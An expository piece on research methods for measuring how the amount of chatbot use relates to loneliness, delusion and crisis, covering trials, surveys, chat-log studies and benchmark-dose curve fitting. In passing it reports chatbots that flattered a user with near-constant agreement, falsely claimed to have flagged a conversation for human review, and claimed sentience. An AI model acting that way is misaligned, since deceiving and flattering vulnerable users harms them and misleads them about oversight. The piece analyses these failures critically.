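None of these trials compared several amounts of use, which a dose-response curve requires. A trial could assign people to 10, 60 or 180 minutes a day, but it is hard to justify asking a light user to spend three hours a day on something that may be harmful, and many people would ignore the instruction.

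In an encouragement design, researchers randomise a nudge and leave the choice to the participant. One group might get a daily reminder to use the chatbot, and the other no reminder. Suppose the reminder adds an average of 15 minutes a day, and after a month the encouraged group is 0.03 SD lonelier. The effect of use is then

effect per daily hour = difference in outcome / difference in use = 0.03 SD / 0.25 hours = 0.12 SD

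The comparison must include everyone in each group, whether or not they followed the reminder. Dropping those who ignored it would bring back the confounding that randomisation removed.

This estimate assumes that the reminder affects loneliness only by changing how much people use the chatbot. That would be false if a cheerful daily message itself made people less lonely or changed what they talked about. The estimate also assumes that the reminder doesn't lead anyone to use the chatbot less, as it might if it annoyed them. Even if both assumptions hold, the result applies only to people who changed their use because of the reminder, and these may not include the heaviest users. Stating the effect per hour also assumes that an extra hour of use has four times the effect of an extra 15 minutes.

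Encouraging participants to use a chatbot less is usually more ethical than encouraging them to use it more, because nobody gets more exposure than they had chosen. Researchers could recruit people who already spend over an hour a day on a chatbot and send half of them suggestions to do something else in the evening. They would calculate the effect as in a trial that encourages more use, but with the signs reversed.

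Daily caps can produce larger differences in use. Researchers could randomly assign heavy users to a limit of 15, 30 or 60 minutes a day, or to no limit. Comparing these groups would also show whether the effect is proportional to the time spent. Participants may switch to another chatbot, so the study has to measure their total chatbot use. A cap should not cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. The software could lift the cap and alert a trained person when a user mentions suicide. The extra use would still count toward the group's exposure.

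Blocking access does not guarantee compliance. U.S. Right to Know's *Blocking mobile phone internet for two weeks may boost mood* describes a trial in which only 119 of 467 adults kept mobile internet blocked on their phones for at least 10 of 14 days. Of the people assigned to two weeks without AI, 214 of 306 finished the trial and fully complied. The researchers offered them an $80 bonus for complying and recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week. Such payments make a trial feasible, but recruiting this way excludes people who would not give up a chatbot for that amount, who may be the most dependent on it.

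Researchers also need to write stopping rules before a trial begins. A rule might end one participant's assigned use and have a clinician call them after three nights of very little sleep or any report of suicidal thoughts. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, and participants used it only to report technical problems. But a person who is becoming delusional may not think anything is wrong, so a trial should not rely on a button alone.

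An independent committee could check the results at set times and stop the whole trial if one group is clearly doing worse. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the committee used the usual 5% significance level at each of five evenly spaced checks, it would have about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of something harmless. Committees therefore demand stronger evidence at early checks. When a rule takes someone off their assigned chatbot use, the researchers should keep following that person and count them in their original group, or the group with the most harm could look the healthiest.

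### How many people a trial needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, two equal groups each need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | About 175 |
| 0.1 SD | About 1,570 |
| 0.03 SD | About 17,400 |

A trial of the reminder in the example would therefore need nearly 35,000 people in total. Even then, the 95% confidence interval around 0.12 SD per daily hour would run from about 0.04 to 0.20. If each hour has the same effect, increasing the difference in daily use between groups from 15 minutes to 50 would shift the outcome by 0.1 SD, and 1,570 people per group would be enough. Creating a larger difference in use is much cheaper than recruiting more people.

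Adjusting for each person's score at the start also reduces the number of people needed, because someone who is lonely in week one is usually lonely in week four. If the scores from those two weeks have a correlation of 0.8, the number needed falls by 64%, from 17,400 per group to about 6,300.

Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the size of the effect they found (−0.10 SD). Their repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than a single survey would have. Still, a statistically significant result tends to overstate the effect when a trial has few participants for the size of that effect, so the finding needs to be replicated in a larger trial.

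### Dropout and the people trials leave out

If 20% of participants drop out, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, researchers need to recruit about 21,800 people per group to finish with 17,400. Dropout is a more serious problem when the groups lose different kinds of people. In that trial, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with only 74.3% of the one-day group, probably because the 14-day group had a large bonus to wait for.

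The extra people who stayed in the 14-day group made up about 14% of its finishers. They could account for the whole difference of 0.10 SD only if their loneliness fell by about 0.7 SD more than that of the other finishers. That is a large drop for two weeks, so uneven dropout alone is unlikely to explain the result, though it could have made the effect look somewhat larger or smaller. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91.2% of those who started reached the end, with no difference between the assigned groups.

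Even a trial with no dropout can miss the people at greatest risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A random sample of 2,000 users would include about three such people, and a sample would need about 67,000 users to include 100. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery affected people with weaker social networks more than others, but weak social ties are common and differ from a history of psychosis.

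Averages can also hide severe harm to a small group. Suppose heavy use worsened the mental health of 0.15% of users by 2 SD and left everyone else unaffected. The average effect would be 0.003 SD, and detecting it would take about 1.7 million people per group. Finding no average effect on wellbeing after a few hours of use is therefore compatible with the cases that first raised concern.

Researchers could recruit at-risk people, for example through clinics, and measure sleep, certainty in unusual beliefs and contact with other people instead of general wellbeing. It would be wrong to ask such people to use chatbots more, but a trial could offer half of them clinician-supervised help to cut down and offer the other half the same help a month later. If the amount of use contributes to their symptoms, the first group should improve sooner.

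## Learning from ordinary use: logs, surveys and case reports

Chat logs, surveys and case reports can cover amounts of use that trials leave out. Some people choose to spend ten hours a day with a chatbot, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign anyone to do that. But people who choose heavy use may already differ from those who don't.

### Chat logs from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbot use. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, and the longest had 5,067 messages. One person's log contains 31% of the messages.

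Eleven of the logs cover a known number of days. In these logs, the person and the chatbot exchanged an average of between 6 and 208 messages a day, or about 3 to 104 turns. Many ordinary users reach the low end of that range. Either some people come to harm at modest levels of use, or they had a few weeks of intense use that a long average doesn't show. The second explanation is quite possible, because the log with the lowest average covers 882 days.

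The researchers also examined what was associated with longer conversations. For every message, they predicted how many more would follow, controlling for how far through the conversation it came. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

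These figures are easy to misread, because

messages still to come = total length × (1 − position)

where the position is the share of the conversation already over. If two messages both come halfway through, more can follow one than the other only if its conversation is longer in total. The regression thus shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, which would also be true if long conversations led to romance. A better test would take conversations that have all reached message 20 and compare how long they continue with and without a romantic message so far. Even then, someone already in love with the chatbot might have kept talking anyway.

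The study has no comparison group. The researchers recruited through public appeals, a support group and journalists, and they left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They would therefore have excluded a log of 100,000 messages from someone who stayed well, though it would have been very informative. DelusionEval, the replay test that uses excerpts from the same logs, measures how models respond to such conversations, not how often such conversations occur.

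A donated log may also omit some of what the user read. ChatGPT exports each conversation as a tree, which branches wherever the user edited a message or asked for a new reply, and the researchers kept only one branch. If a user asked for five new replies until the chatbot agreed, it could appear to have agreed the first time.

### Case reports without a denominator

Adler studied one person, Allan Brooks, in much more detail. Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT took 300 hours, according to Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (2025). Over a month, that is ten hours a day, more than 100 times the average in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Brooks had no history of mental illness, and he came out of his delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

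Adler ran ChatGPT's messages to Brooks through classifiers OpenAI had published with its MIT research. Futurism reports that more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. His exposure was therefore both very long and very intense, and the effects of length and intensity cannot be separated in a single case.

His case also shows how a company can fail to count such harm. ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. When he wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, he received instructions on how to change what ChatGPT called him and how to rate a bad answer.

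*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* covers 185 accounts, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Only 64 accounts, about a third, gave a duration of use. The median was 12 months, and the middle half ranged from 5 to 24 months. These figures are for how long people had used a chatbot, not how long it took for harm to begin.

Using a chatbot for a year may be quite ordinary. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI without selecting them for harm, and about half had used it for more than a year. The comparison with the harm reports is rough, because most of those reports concerned ChatGPT and the survey left out people in their first month of use.

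Researchers cannot calculate a rate of harm from the reports either. Of the reports, 126 involved ChatGPT, which had about 900 million weekly users. That is about one report per seven million users, but the figure mostly reflects how few people found and filled in a support group's web form. Someone who felt worse after two evenings with a chatbot would probably never look for such a form, so the reports overrepresent severe cases.

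Memory and point of view also affect the reports. Loss of insight, meaning that people did not recognise their beliefs as mistaken, was 38 percentage points more common in accounts by others than in accounts by the people affected. Of the 86 reports that dated the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. These changes may have contributed to the concentration of reports in those months, but so may growing chatbot use and the timing of the form, which opened in August, when people could most easily remember the spring and summer.

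Medical records let researchers avoid relying on volunteers. The study of the 19 chat logs cites Olsen and colleagues' review of psychiatrists' notes, in which they found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Psychiatric services record how many patients they treat, so researchers can calculate a rate of recorded cases. However, the notes mention chatbots only if the patient or the doctor brought them up.

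### Surveys of use and mood

Surveys include people who came to no harm, which makes comparisons possible. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) asked 20,847 people how often they used AI and scored their depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than those who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than those who never used it. The odds of at least moderate depression were 29% higher among people who used AI at least daily than among everyone else.

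A simple dose-response relation would predict a higher score for people who used AI several times a day than for those who used it once a day. The two estimates are close enough that chance could explain which one is higher. Perlis and colleagues found a link between depressive symptoms and personal use of AI, but not use for work or school. They write that their results are equally consistent with depression leading to more AI use.

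Another survey, *Beyond Frequency*, found no link between frequency of use and depressive symptoms among Chinese university students after adjustment. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for companionship or programming had slightly more. The average frequency was 4.27 on a five-point scale, so the survey had few light users for comparison.

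Even the direction of the association depends on the measure. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Those who used AI for companionship scored 1.2 points lower on a short loneliness scale than those who did not. Among the companionship users, however, loneliness was 0.75 points higher for each extra point of emotional dependence. A chatbot may comfort many people while the loneliest come to depend on it, or dependence may itself make people lonelier. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish these explanations.

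Distress probably leads some people to use chatbots. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an October 2025 survey of 1,805 US adults under 50, 35% said they used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week. Ophir and colleagues argued that distress could also help explain the link between voluntary use and worse outcomes in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

Researchers can use company logs to follow the same people over time. Phang and colleagues counted people as heavy users if, on at least one day, they were among the 1,000 who sent the most messages in ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. Among heavy users with at least 14 days of use, the share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell over time for most people and rose for a small group. But people who enter a study on an unusually intense day are likely to be closer to their normal level later, which could explain some of the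 falls. OpenAI also knew too little about the users to tell whether the rises came from the model or from events in their lives.

Zhang and colleagues followed their Character.AI users for an average of 12 months. Baseline use had no clear direct association with later well-being. People who were still using the app heavily at follow-up had lower well-being, but the researchers measured that use and well-being at the same time, so either could have affected the other. Only 439 of the 1,182 people returned, and heavier users were less likely to do so. Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout statistically, but no correction can fully account for people who left for unrecorded reasons.

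These weaknesses are common in this field. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed 51 papers on chatbot engagement and dependence. Of these, 22 reported such associations, personal experiences or changes over time, and Yan rated none of them as strong evidence of cause and effect.

### A difference that use did not cause

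An example shows how large a misleading association can be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 chatbot users have low mood before the study starts. Of these, 60% use the chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of the other 800. Harm later affects 30% of the people with low mood and 5% of the others, however much they use the chatbot.

| Mood at the start | Heavy users | Harmed | Light users | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
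| Low | 120 | 36 | 80 | 24 |
| Not low | 160 | 8 | 640 | 32 |
| All | 280 | 44 (15.7%) | 720 | 56 (7.8%) |

In this example, heavy users come to harm twice as often as light users, although use has no effect. The whole difference is due to confounding, because 43% of heavy users started with low mood, compared with 11% of light users. If a survey had asked the same people only about their use and current mood, it would have found low mood about four times as common among heavy users. This would be reverse causation, since low mood led to heavy use.

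Reweighting can remove the difference. Each person is weighted by 1 divided by the probability that someone with their mood has their level of use. People with low mood had a 60% chance of being heavy users, so each heavy user with low mood counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67 people. The 120 heavy users with low mood then represent all 200 people with low mood, and their 36 cases of harm become 60. The other 160 heavy users each count as 5 people and represent the other 800, so their 8 cases become 40. The reweighted rate of harm among heavy users is therefore 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

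The same calculation for light users uses weights of 2.5 for people with low mood and 1.25 for the rest. It gives 60 + 40 = 100 cases in 1,000, which is again 10%.

Reweighting by mood works only if the researchers measured mood well. Suppose the questionnaire misses half of the people with low mood, at random. After reweighting by recorded mood, the rates would be 13.6% for heavy users and 8.8% for light users. More than half of the false difference would remain, and a reader could easily mistake it for an effect of use.

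### When use and distress affect each other

In the example, mood affected use but not the reverse. Over several weeks, each can affect the other. Someone who feels distressed may talk to a chatbot more, and the extra conversation may deepen the distress, which leads to more use the next week. Statisticians call this time-varying confounding. Ordinary adjustment for distress fails because distress in the second week is partly a result of use in the first.

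Suppose two groups of 500 people are alike before week 1, when one group uses a chatbot heavily and the other uses it lightly. By the start of week 2, 40% of the heavy users and 20% of the light users are distressed. In week 2, 60% of all the distressed people use the chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of the others. Then 30% of the distressed people and 5% of the others are harmed, regardless of how much they used the chatbot in week 2.

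Heavy use in week 1 therefore raises the risk of harm from 10% to 15%, because it makes more people distressed. Use in week 2 has no effect.

| Use in weeks 1 and 2 | People | Harm without adjustment | Harm after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, heavy | 180 | 21.7% | 15% |
| Heavy, light | 320 | 11.3% | 15% |
| Light, heavy | 140 | 15.7% | 10% |
| Light, light | 360 | 7.8% | 10% |

Without adjustment, two weeks of heavy use appear to raise the risk by 13.9 percentage points instead of the true 5. If researchers compare only people with the same level of distress in week 2, they find no effect, because the risk at each level (30% or 5%) is the same regardless of use. This comparison removes the real effect of heavy use in week 1 along with the confounding in week 2.

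The epidemiologist James Robins devised the marginal structural model for this problem. It reweights people at every step instead of comparing them within levels of distress. The method has five steps.

1. Divide the study into short periods, such as weeks, and measure distress at the start of each one, before that week's use.
2. Estimate each person's probability of their actual use in each week, given their earlier use and their distress so far. A logistic regression can do this when use is either heavy or light.
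3. Estimate the same probability from earlier use alone.
4. Divide the second probability by the first for each week, and multiply the results across all weeks to get the person's weight.
5. Fit a model of harm and use to the weighted data, without distress as a variable.

As a formula, the weight is

weight = ∏ₖ P(Aₖ | A₁, …, Aₖ₋₁) / P(Aₖ | A₁, …, Aₖ₋₁, L₁, …, Lₖ)

Here Aₖ is the person's use in week k, Lₖ is their distress at the start of that week, and ∏ means multiplying the results for all weeks. The probability in the numerator keeps the weights from becoming larger than necessary.

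In the example, 180 of the 500 people who used the chatbot heavily in week 1 did so again in week 2, so the probability on top is 0.36. A distressed person in this group gets a weight of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6. A person who was not distressed gets 0.36/0.20 = 1.8, because few such people used the chatbot heavily. In week 1 all the weights are 1, since distress had not yet affected use. The model fitted to the weighted data is

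risk of harm = 10% + 5% × (heavy use in week 1) + 0% × (heavy use in week 2)

where heavy use counts as 1 and light use as 0. These are the true effects.

The method's most demanding assumption is that the researchers measured everything that affects both use and later harm at every step, including events such as losing a job. It also assumes that the models that predict use are roughly right, and that "heavy use" means much the same thing for different people. That last assumption is doubtful if some people use the chatbot for coding and others confide in it.

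Every kind of person must also have some chance of each level of use. If only one in 50 of the most distressed people used a chatbot lightly, that person might be weighted to represent all 50, and a few such people could determine the result. Researchers often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the confounding.

Zhang and colleagues had only two surveys, about 12 months apart, so they could not have used this method to follow changes within the year. A study that asked about mood weekly and recorded use automatically could. Some people leave such studies, so researchers also need a second set of weights, which give more influence to remaining participants who resemble those who left.

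### Crises that end a period of use

Grouping people by how long they used a chatbot can create another error. Suppose 1,000 people start using one, and each has a 2% chance of a crisis every month, whether or not they keep using it. Half of them lose interest after a month. The other half plan to continue, but anyone who has a crisis stops. After six months, 11.4% of each half have had a crisis.

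A researcher who compares long-term and short-term users would instead find that long use appears to protect people completely. The 443 people who used the chatbot for the full six months had no crises, because a crisis would have ended their use. The other 557 had 114 crises, a rate of 20.5%.

If people must get through six months unharmed to count as long-term users, comparing them with other users introduces what epidemiologists call immortal time bias. Researchers can avoid this by classifying people only by what has already happened. They then record a crisis in month 4 among people with three months of use, and compare that group with others who were also free of crises at the start of month 4.

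People who quit because they feel worse cause a similar problem. Of the 439 people who returned to the Character.AI study, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues recorded their use at follow-up as zero. If some of them had stopped because the app was making them miserable, the study would pair their low well-being with zero use and underestimate the harm, whereas it would overestimate the harm if others had stopped because they had made friends. The results were similar without these 108 people, but that doesn't show why they quit.

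Early symptoms can also increase chatbot use. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep three hours a night and spend the rest of it typing to a chatbot, weeks before a doctor makes a diagnosis. Researchers can reduce this problem by excluding use in the two weeks before the diagnosis and checking whether earlier use still predicts it. But if two sleepless nights with a chatbot can cause a crisis, excluding those weeks would hide a real effect.

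### Comparing people with themselves

Some differences between heavy and light users, such as personality or a family history of psychosis, are hard to measure but change little from month to month. Comparing each person with themselves over time removes the effect of these differences.

In a case-crossover study, researchers look only at people who had a crisis and compare each person's use in the week before it with their use in an earlier week. Suppose that, of 100 people, 40 used a chatbot heavily only in the week before the crisis and 10 only in the earlier week. The other 50 used it equally in both weeks and do not affect the result. The odds ratio is 40/10 = 4, so heavy use was associated with four times the odds of a crisis in the following days.

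A lost job or a break-up in the final week could still explain both the use and the crisis. Also, if everyone chats more each month, the later week will usually contain more use whether or not a crisis follows. Researchers can check for this trend by making the same comparison over the same dates in people who had no crisis.

The design suits harms with a sudden trigger better than those that build up slowly. If dependence grows over a year, both of the weeks being compared are part of the exposure that caused it, so the comparison may show no difference.

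A self-controlled case series compares how often a person has crises during periods of heavy and light use, including periods after the first crisis. This gives more information when crises can recur, but it assumes that a crisis does not change later use. That assumption is unlikely to hold if the person goes to hospital or deletes the app, and after a death there is no later use to study.

Before-and-after comparisons also need a control group. In the abstinence trial by Zhao and colleagues, problematic use of AI was lower two weeks after the trial than before it, both in people who had given up AI for 14 days and in those who had given it up for one day. Researchers who studied only the first group might have attributed the whole fall to the longer break.

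Researchers can also survey the same people at least three times to separate stable differences between people from changes within each person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* attempted this, but the statistical model did not produce a stable solution. A simpler model linked support from chatbots to lower loneliness later, but also to greater social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness.

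### What company data could answer, and the cost to privacy

AI companies already hold much of the missing information about exposure. They know when each account sent messages, which model replied, whether memory was on and when the account stopped being used. They have these records for people who came to harm and for people who did not, so they could build the comparison group that case reports lack.

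Researchers know much less about what happened to users than about how they used the chatbot. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 answers to a survey on the ChatGPT website, but could also analyse the conversations of only about 400 respondents. A useful study would ask a random sample of users about sleep, mood and major life events every week for several months, and link the answers to their records of use. With consent, it could also include hospital admissions.

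Phang and colleagues protected privacy by having software label the conversations, so that no person read them and the study kept only the labels. But when no person checks the labels, false alarms stay in the data. In the study of the 19 chat logs, software flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, and human readers confirmed only 82. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm. The labels themselves are also sensitive, because a leaked list of accounts marked "suicidal" could do serious damage.

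Researchers can reduce the loss of privacy by studying fewer people. In a nested case-control study, they could compare 500 people who had a confirmed crisis with 2,000 chosen at random from those who were using the chatbot on the same dates and had not had a crisis. This would require detailed records for 2,500 accounts instead of millions, and the company could share daily counts and labels without the text of the conversations.

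Companies could also learn by staggering the release of new features. If a company turns on memory for a random half of accounts a month early, it can compare the two halves almost as in a trial. But Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about and agree to any experiment that concerns their emotional well-being. Asking for consent would exclude some of the most important cases, since a person who believes the company is watching them is unlikely to sign up.

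The 19-log study calls on companies to use secure repositories to share anonymised records of harm and of borderline cases, in which worrying use did not lead to reported harm. Borderline cases would help, but a dose-response study also needs records from ordinary users. Chat logs are hard to anonymise, which is why the long histories used with DelusionEval remain unpublished.

Outside access matters because companies choose what to publish. Adler has warned, in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, that they tend to share information that reflects well on them. An independent group could write down its analysis plan in advance, run the analysis on the company's computers and take away only the totals. The company would keep the conversations but would no longer decide which results the public sees.

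## Fitting a dose-response curve

The analysis starts with a table of outcomes at each amount of exposure, whether the data come from a model test, a trial or company records. In the invented example below, researchers sent the same test message in 250 separate conversations, after 0, 50, 100, 200 or 400 earlier messages, and counted the unsafe replies. The last column comes from a curve fitted to the data.

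| Earlier messages | Conversations | Unsafe replies | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3 | 6% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 50 | 3 | 6% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 9.7% |
| 200 | 50 | 7 | 14% | 13.9% |
| 400 | 50 | 11 | 22% | 21.7% |

The counts alone don't show the risk at 300 messages, or whether the first 50 messages are harmless. Researchers can estimate both by fitting a curve, but they have to assume its shape and justify that choice.

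### Five common shapes

| Shape | As exposure grows | What it would mean for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Each extra unit adds the same risk | An hour less per week helps light and heavy users equally |
| Threshold | Risk stays level up to a point, then rises | Ordinary use is harmless, and only heavy use matters |
| S-shape | Risk rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off | Most of the danger develops within a fairly narrow range |
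| Plateau | Risk rises early, then levels off | The harm comes early, and further use adds little |
| U-shape | Risk falls, then rises | Moderate use helps, perhaps by easing loneliness, and heavy use harms |

Some of these shapes have already appeared in chatbot tests. Salmani and Lewis found something close to a plateau, with most of the fall in safe replies coming within the first few turns. Intensity can also have its own curve. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the effects of warmth mostly peaked in the middle of the range of settings.

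Several curve shapes often fit the same data. In the invented table, the failure rate is 6% at both 0 and 50 messages, which is consistent with a threshold but also with the smooth curve. The smooth curve predicts between three and four unsafe replies at 50 messages, and chance could easily explain the difference from the observed three. Researchers would need about 4,400 conversations at each length to reliably tell a rate of 6% from one of 7.5%.

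### Choosing exposure levels

If a test uses only two conversation lengths, such as 0 and 400 messages, every curve that passes through both points fits the results equally well. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), written for studies of toxic chemicals, recommends several exposure levels, including at least one near the level that produces the smallest increase in risk that matters. In simulated studies it cites, estimates were most precise when two levels raised the risk above the background rate and one of them raised it by about that much. They were least precise when only one level raised the risk, and raised it by far more.

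For a chatbot test, researchers could start with a few widely spaced lengths and then add more where failures start to increase. If every tested length above zero gives the same high failure rate, the rate rose somewhere below the shortest of them, and researchers would have to test shorter conversations to find where. To detect a U-shape, a study needs groups with no, moderate and heavy use. A trial that compared only heavy use with none might find no difference even if moderate users did better than both.

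The choice of scale can also determine whether a curve appears at all. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI with others who did not. The dependent group used chatbots more often and was more likely to report that their use had increased a lot, but the two groups did not differ significantly in session length. A curve for dependence might therefore rise with frequency of use but stay flat with session length. The study relied on self-reports, so it cannot show whether frequent use caused the dependence.

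### Several measurements from each person

In most studies, each person or conversation supplies several measurements. A common way to analyse them is a mixed-effects model:

yᵢⱼ = f(xᵢⱼ) + uᵢ + vᵢ·xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the outcome for person i at measurement j, such as a loneliness score, and xᵢⱼ is that person's exposure at the time. The function f is the average curve. uᵢ lets each person start above or below average, vᵢ lets each person's outcome change faster or more slowly, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining error. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually model the log odds of the outcome.

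Kirk and colleagues fitted a model of this type to 37,556 ratings of how engaging the chatbot was, from 1,996 people. Each person used a chatbot with only one level of warmth, so their ratings are not independent tests of the effect of warmth. If each person's ratings had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the full set would provide about as much information about that effect as 3,800 independent ratings.

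Replies from one conversation tend to resemble each other, as do pups from one litter in toxicology studies. In an example from the EPA guidance, a curve for skeletal malformations in mice fitted the data adequately when the model allowed for the resemblance between littermates, and fitted them very poorly when it did not.

The function f should be flexible enough to reveal an unexpected shape. Kirk and colleagues used polynomials with squared and cubed terms. These curves can bend, but they may swing wildly at the ends of the data. Splines, the joined curves that drug researchers use to weight past doses, are usually steadier, especially if the analyst makes them straight at both ends.

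A mixed-effects model does not remove confounding by itself. Researchers can compare people with themselves by including each person's average use as a separate variable. The curve then describes what happens when someone uses a chatbot more than they usually do.

### Where long exposures are rare

Most people use chatbots lightly, so the right-hand end of a dose-response curve often depends on very few people. Suppose 40 of 900 light users and 2 of the 10 heaviest users come to harm. The rate of harm is about 4% for the light users (95% confidence interval about 3% to 6%) and 20% for the heaviest users (about 3% to 56%). A line through these two rates would rise steeply, but the data are also consistent with no rise.

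A published graph should show the curve only over the range of exposure in the data, with a confidence band and the number of people at each level of exposure. Researchers can calculate the band by resampling people or conversations as whole units and refitting the curve each time. The band depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and a straight line can have a misleadingly narrow band where there are almost no data. Plotting several fitted shapes together shows how much this assumption matters.

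### The benchmark dose

Regulators often need to reduce a curve to a single number. For many years they used the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose at which a study found no statistically significant harm. In the invented table, this level is 200 messages, because seven unsafe replies are not significantly more than three, even though the rate has more than doubled. With only 20 conversations at each length and roughly the same rates, the level would rise to at least 400 messages, so a smaller study would make the chatbot look safer.

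The EPA gives similar figures for animal studies. If none of six animals shows an effect, the true rate could still be as high as 49%, and if none of 50 does, as high as 7%. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, estimates that for yes-or-no outcomes, the average effect at the "no-effect" level is close to 10%. This level must also be one of the doses the researchers happened to test.

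Both agencies now prefer the benchmark dose, which is the exposure at which the fitted curve reaches a chosen increase in risk. For yes-or-no outcomes, they usually measure the increase as extra risk:

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

P(d) is the risk at dose d, and P(0) is the risk with no exposure. If 5% of replies are unsafe with no history, an extra risk of 10% means that 14.5% are unsafe, because the 10% applies to the 95% that would otherwise have been safe.

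The fitted curve in the invented example is

extra risk = 1 − e^(−bd)

where d is the number of earlier messages and b is the slope at the start of the curve. Rounded to one digit, the best estimate of b is 0.0005 per message. Setting the extra risk to 10% gives

d = −ln(0.9) / 0.0005 ≈ 211 messages

or about 105 turns. But b is uncertain, and its upper 95% confidence limit is 0.0008. With that value, the same calculation gives about 132 messages, or 66 turns. Regulators generally start from this lower figure. If the curve has the right shape, they can be 95% confident that the extra risk at 132 messages is no more than 10%.

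With only 20 conversations at each length and similar rates, the upper limit on b would rise to about 0.001, and the cautious figure would fall to about 105 messages. Weak evidence therefore makes the benchmark stricter but the no-effect level more lenient.

The benchmark dose also depends on the shape of the curve. In an EPA example, 6 of 50 unexposed mice developed liver tumours, compared with 10 of 49 at a low dose and 19 of 50 at a high one. A curve of the same form as the one above gave a benchmark dose of 1.88 milligrams per kilogram a day, with a lower limit of 1.20 as the cautious estimate. Adding a squared term raised the benchmark dose by more than half, to 2.91, but raised the lower limit only to 1.25. To include uncertainty about the shape in the final interval, More and colleagues recommend averaging over several curves instead of choosing one.

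The 10% figure is a convention. EPA recommends reporting it because it is near the smallest increase that many animal studies can detect, not because a 10% risk is acceptable. Researchers often use 1% for human data, and a lower figure also makes sense for severe outcomes. A researcher testing chatbots might use 10% for excessive praise and 1% for responses that encourage self-harm.

In the invented example, the extra risk reaches 1% at about 20 messages, or at 13 if b is set to its upper limit. Both figures are below 50 messages, the shortest history tested, so they depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. If there were a threshold at 50 messages, both would be far too low. Before relying on them, researchers would need to test many conversations with 10 to 30 earlier messages.

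The European method also assumes that harm only increases, or only decreases, with dose. If moderate chatbot use helps people, the risk curve would be U-shaped, and researchers would need to find its lowest point and measure the increase in risk from there. More and colleagues left human observational data to separate guidance because such studies raise their own problems, so chatbot researchers cannot simply adopt the procedure for animal studies.

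### A steep curve inside a flat one

A single curve can be wrong for almost everyone. Suppose that 3% of users have had a psychotic episode and that their extra risk of relapse follows the same formula, with b = 0.01 per message, while chatbot use has no effect on the other 97%.

| Messages | Previous psychosis | Everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 39% | 0% | 1.2% |
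| 100 | 63% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 500 | 99% | 0% | 3.0% |

The vulnerable group's extra risk reaches 10% after about 11 messages, but the average curve levels off at 3%. It levels off because nearly everyone who could be harmed already has been, though this could be mistaken for evidence that long use is no more dangerous than moderate use.

Researchers can look for such differences by giving each group its own curve within one model. The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues provides evidence that the topic of conversation changes the curve over time. In the first week, people assigned to emotional topics scored 7 points higher on a 100-point scale of reliance on the chatbot than those assigned to politics. By the fourth week, the gap was 10 points. The gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal information grew from 4 points to 9. An average over both topics would have hidden much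 of this growth.

The curve may also depend on why people use the chatbot. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who mainly used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, and the link was stronger among those who used them more intensely (β = −0.31 for the interaction). This is consistent with a steeper curve for companionship, but people in distress may also seek more companionship from a chatbot.

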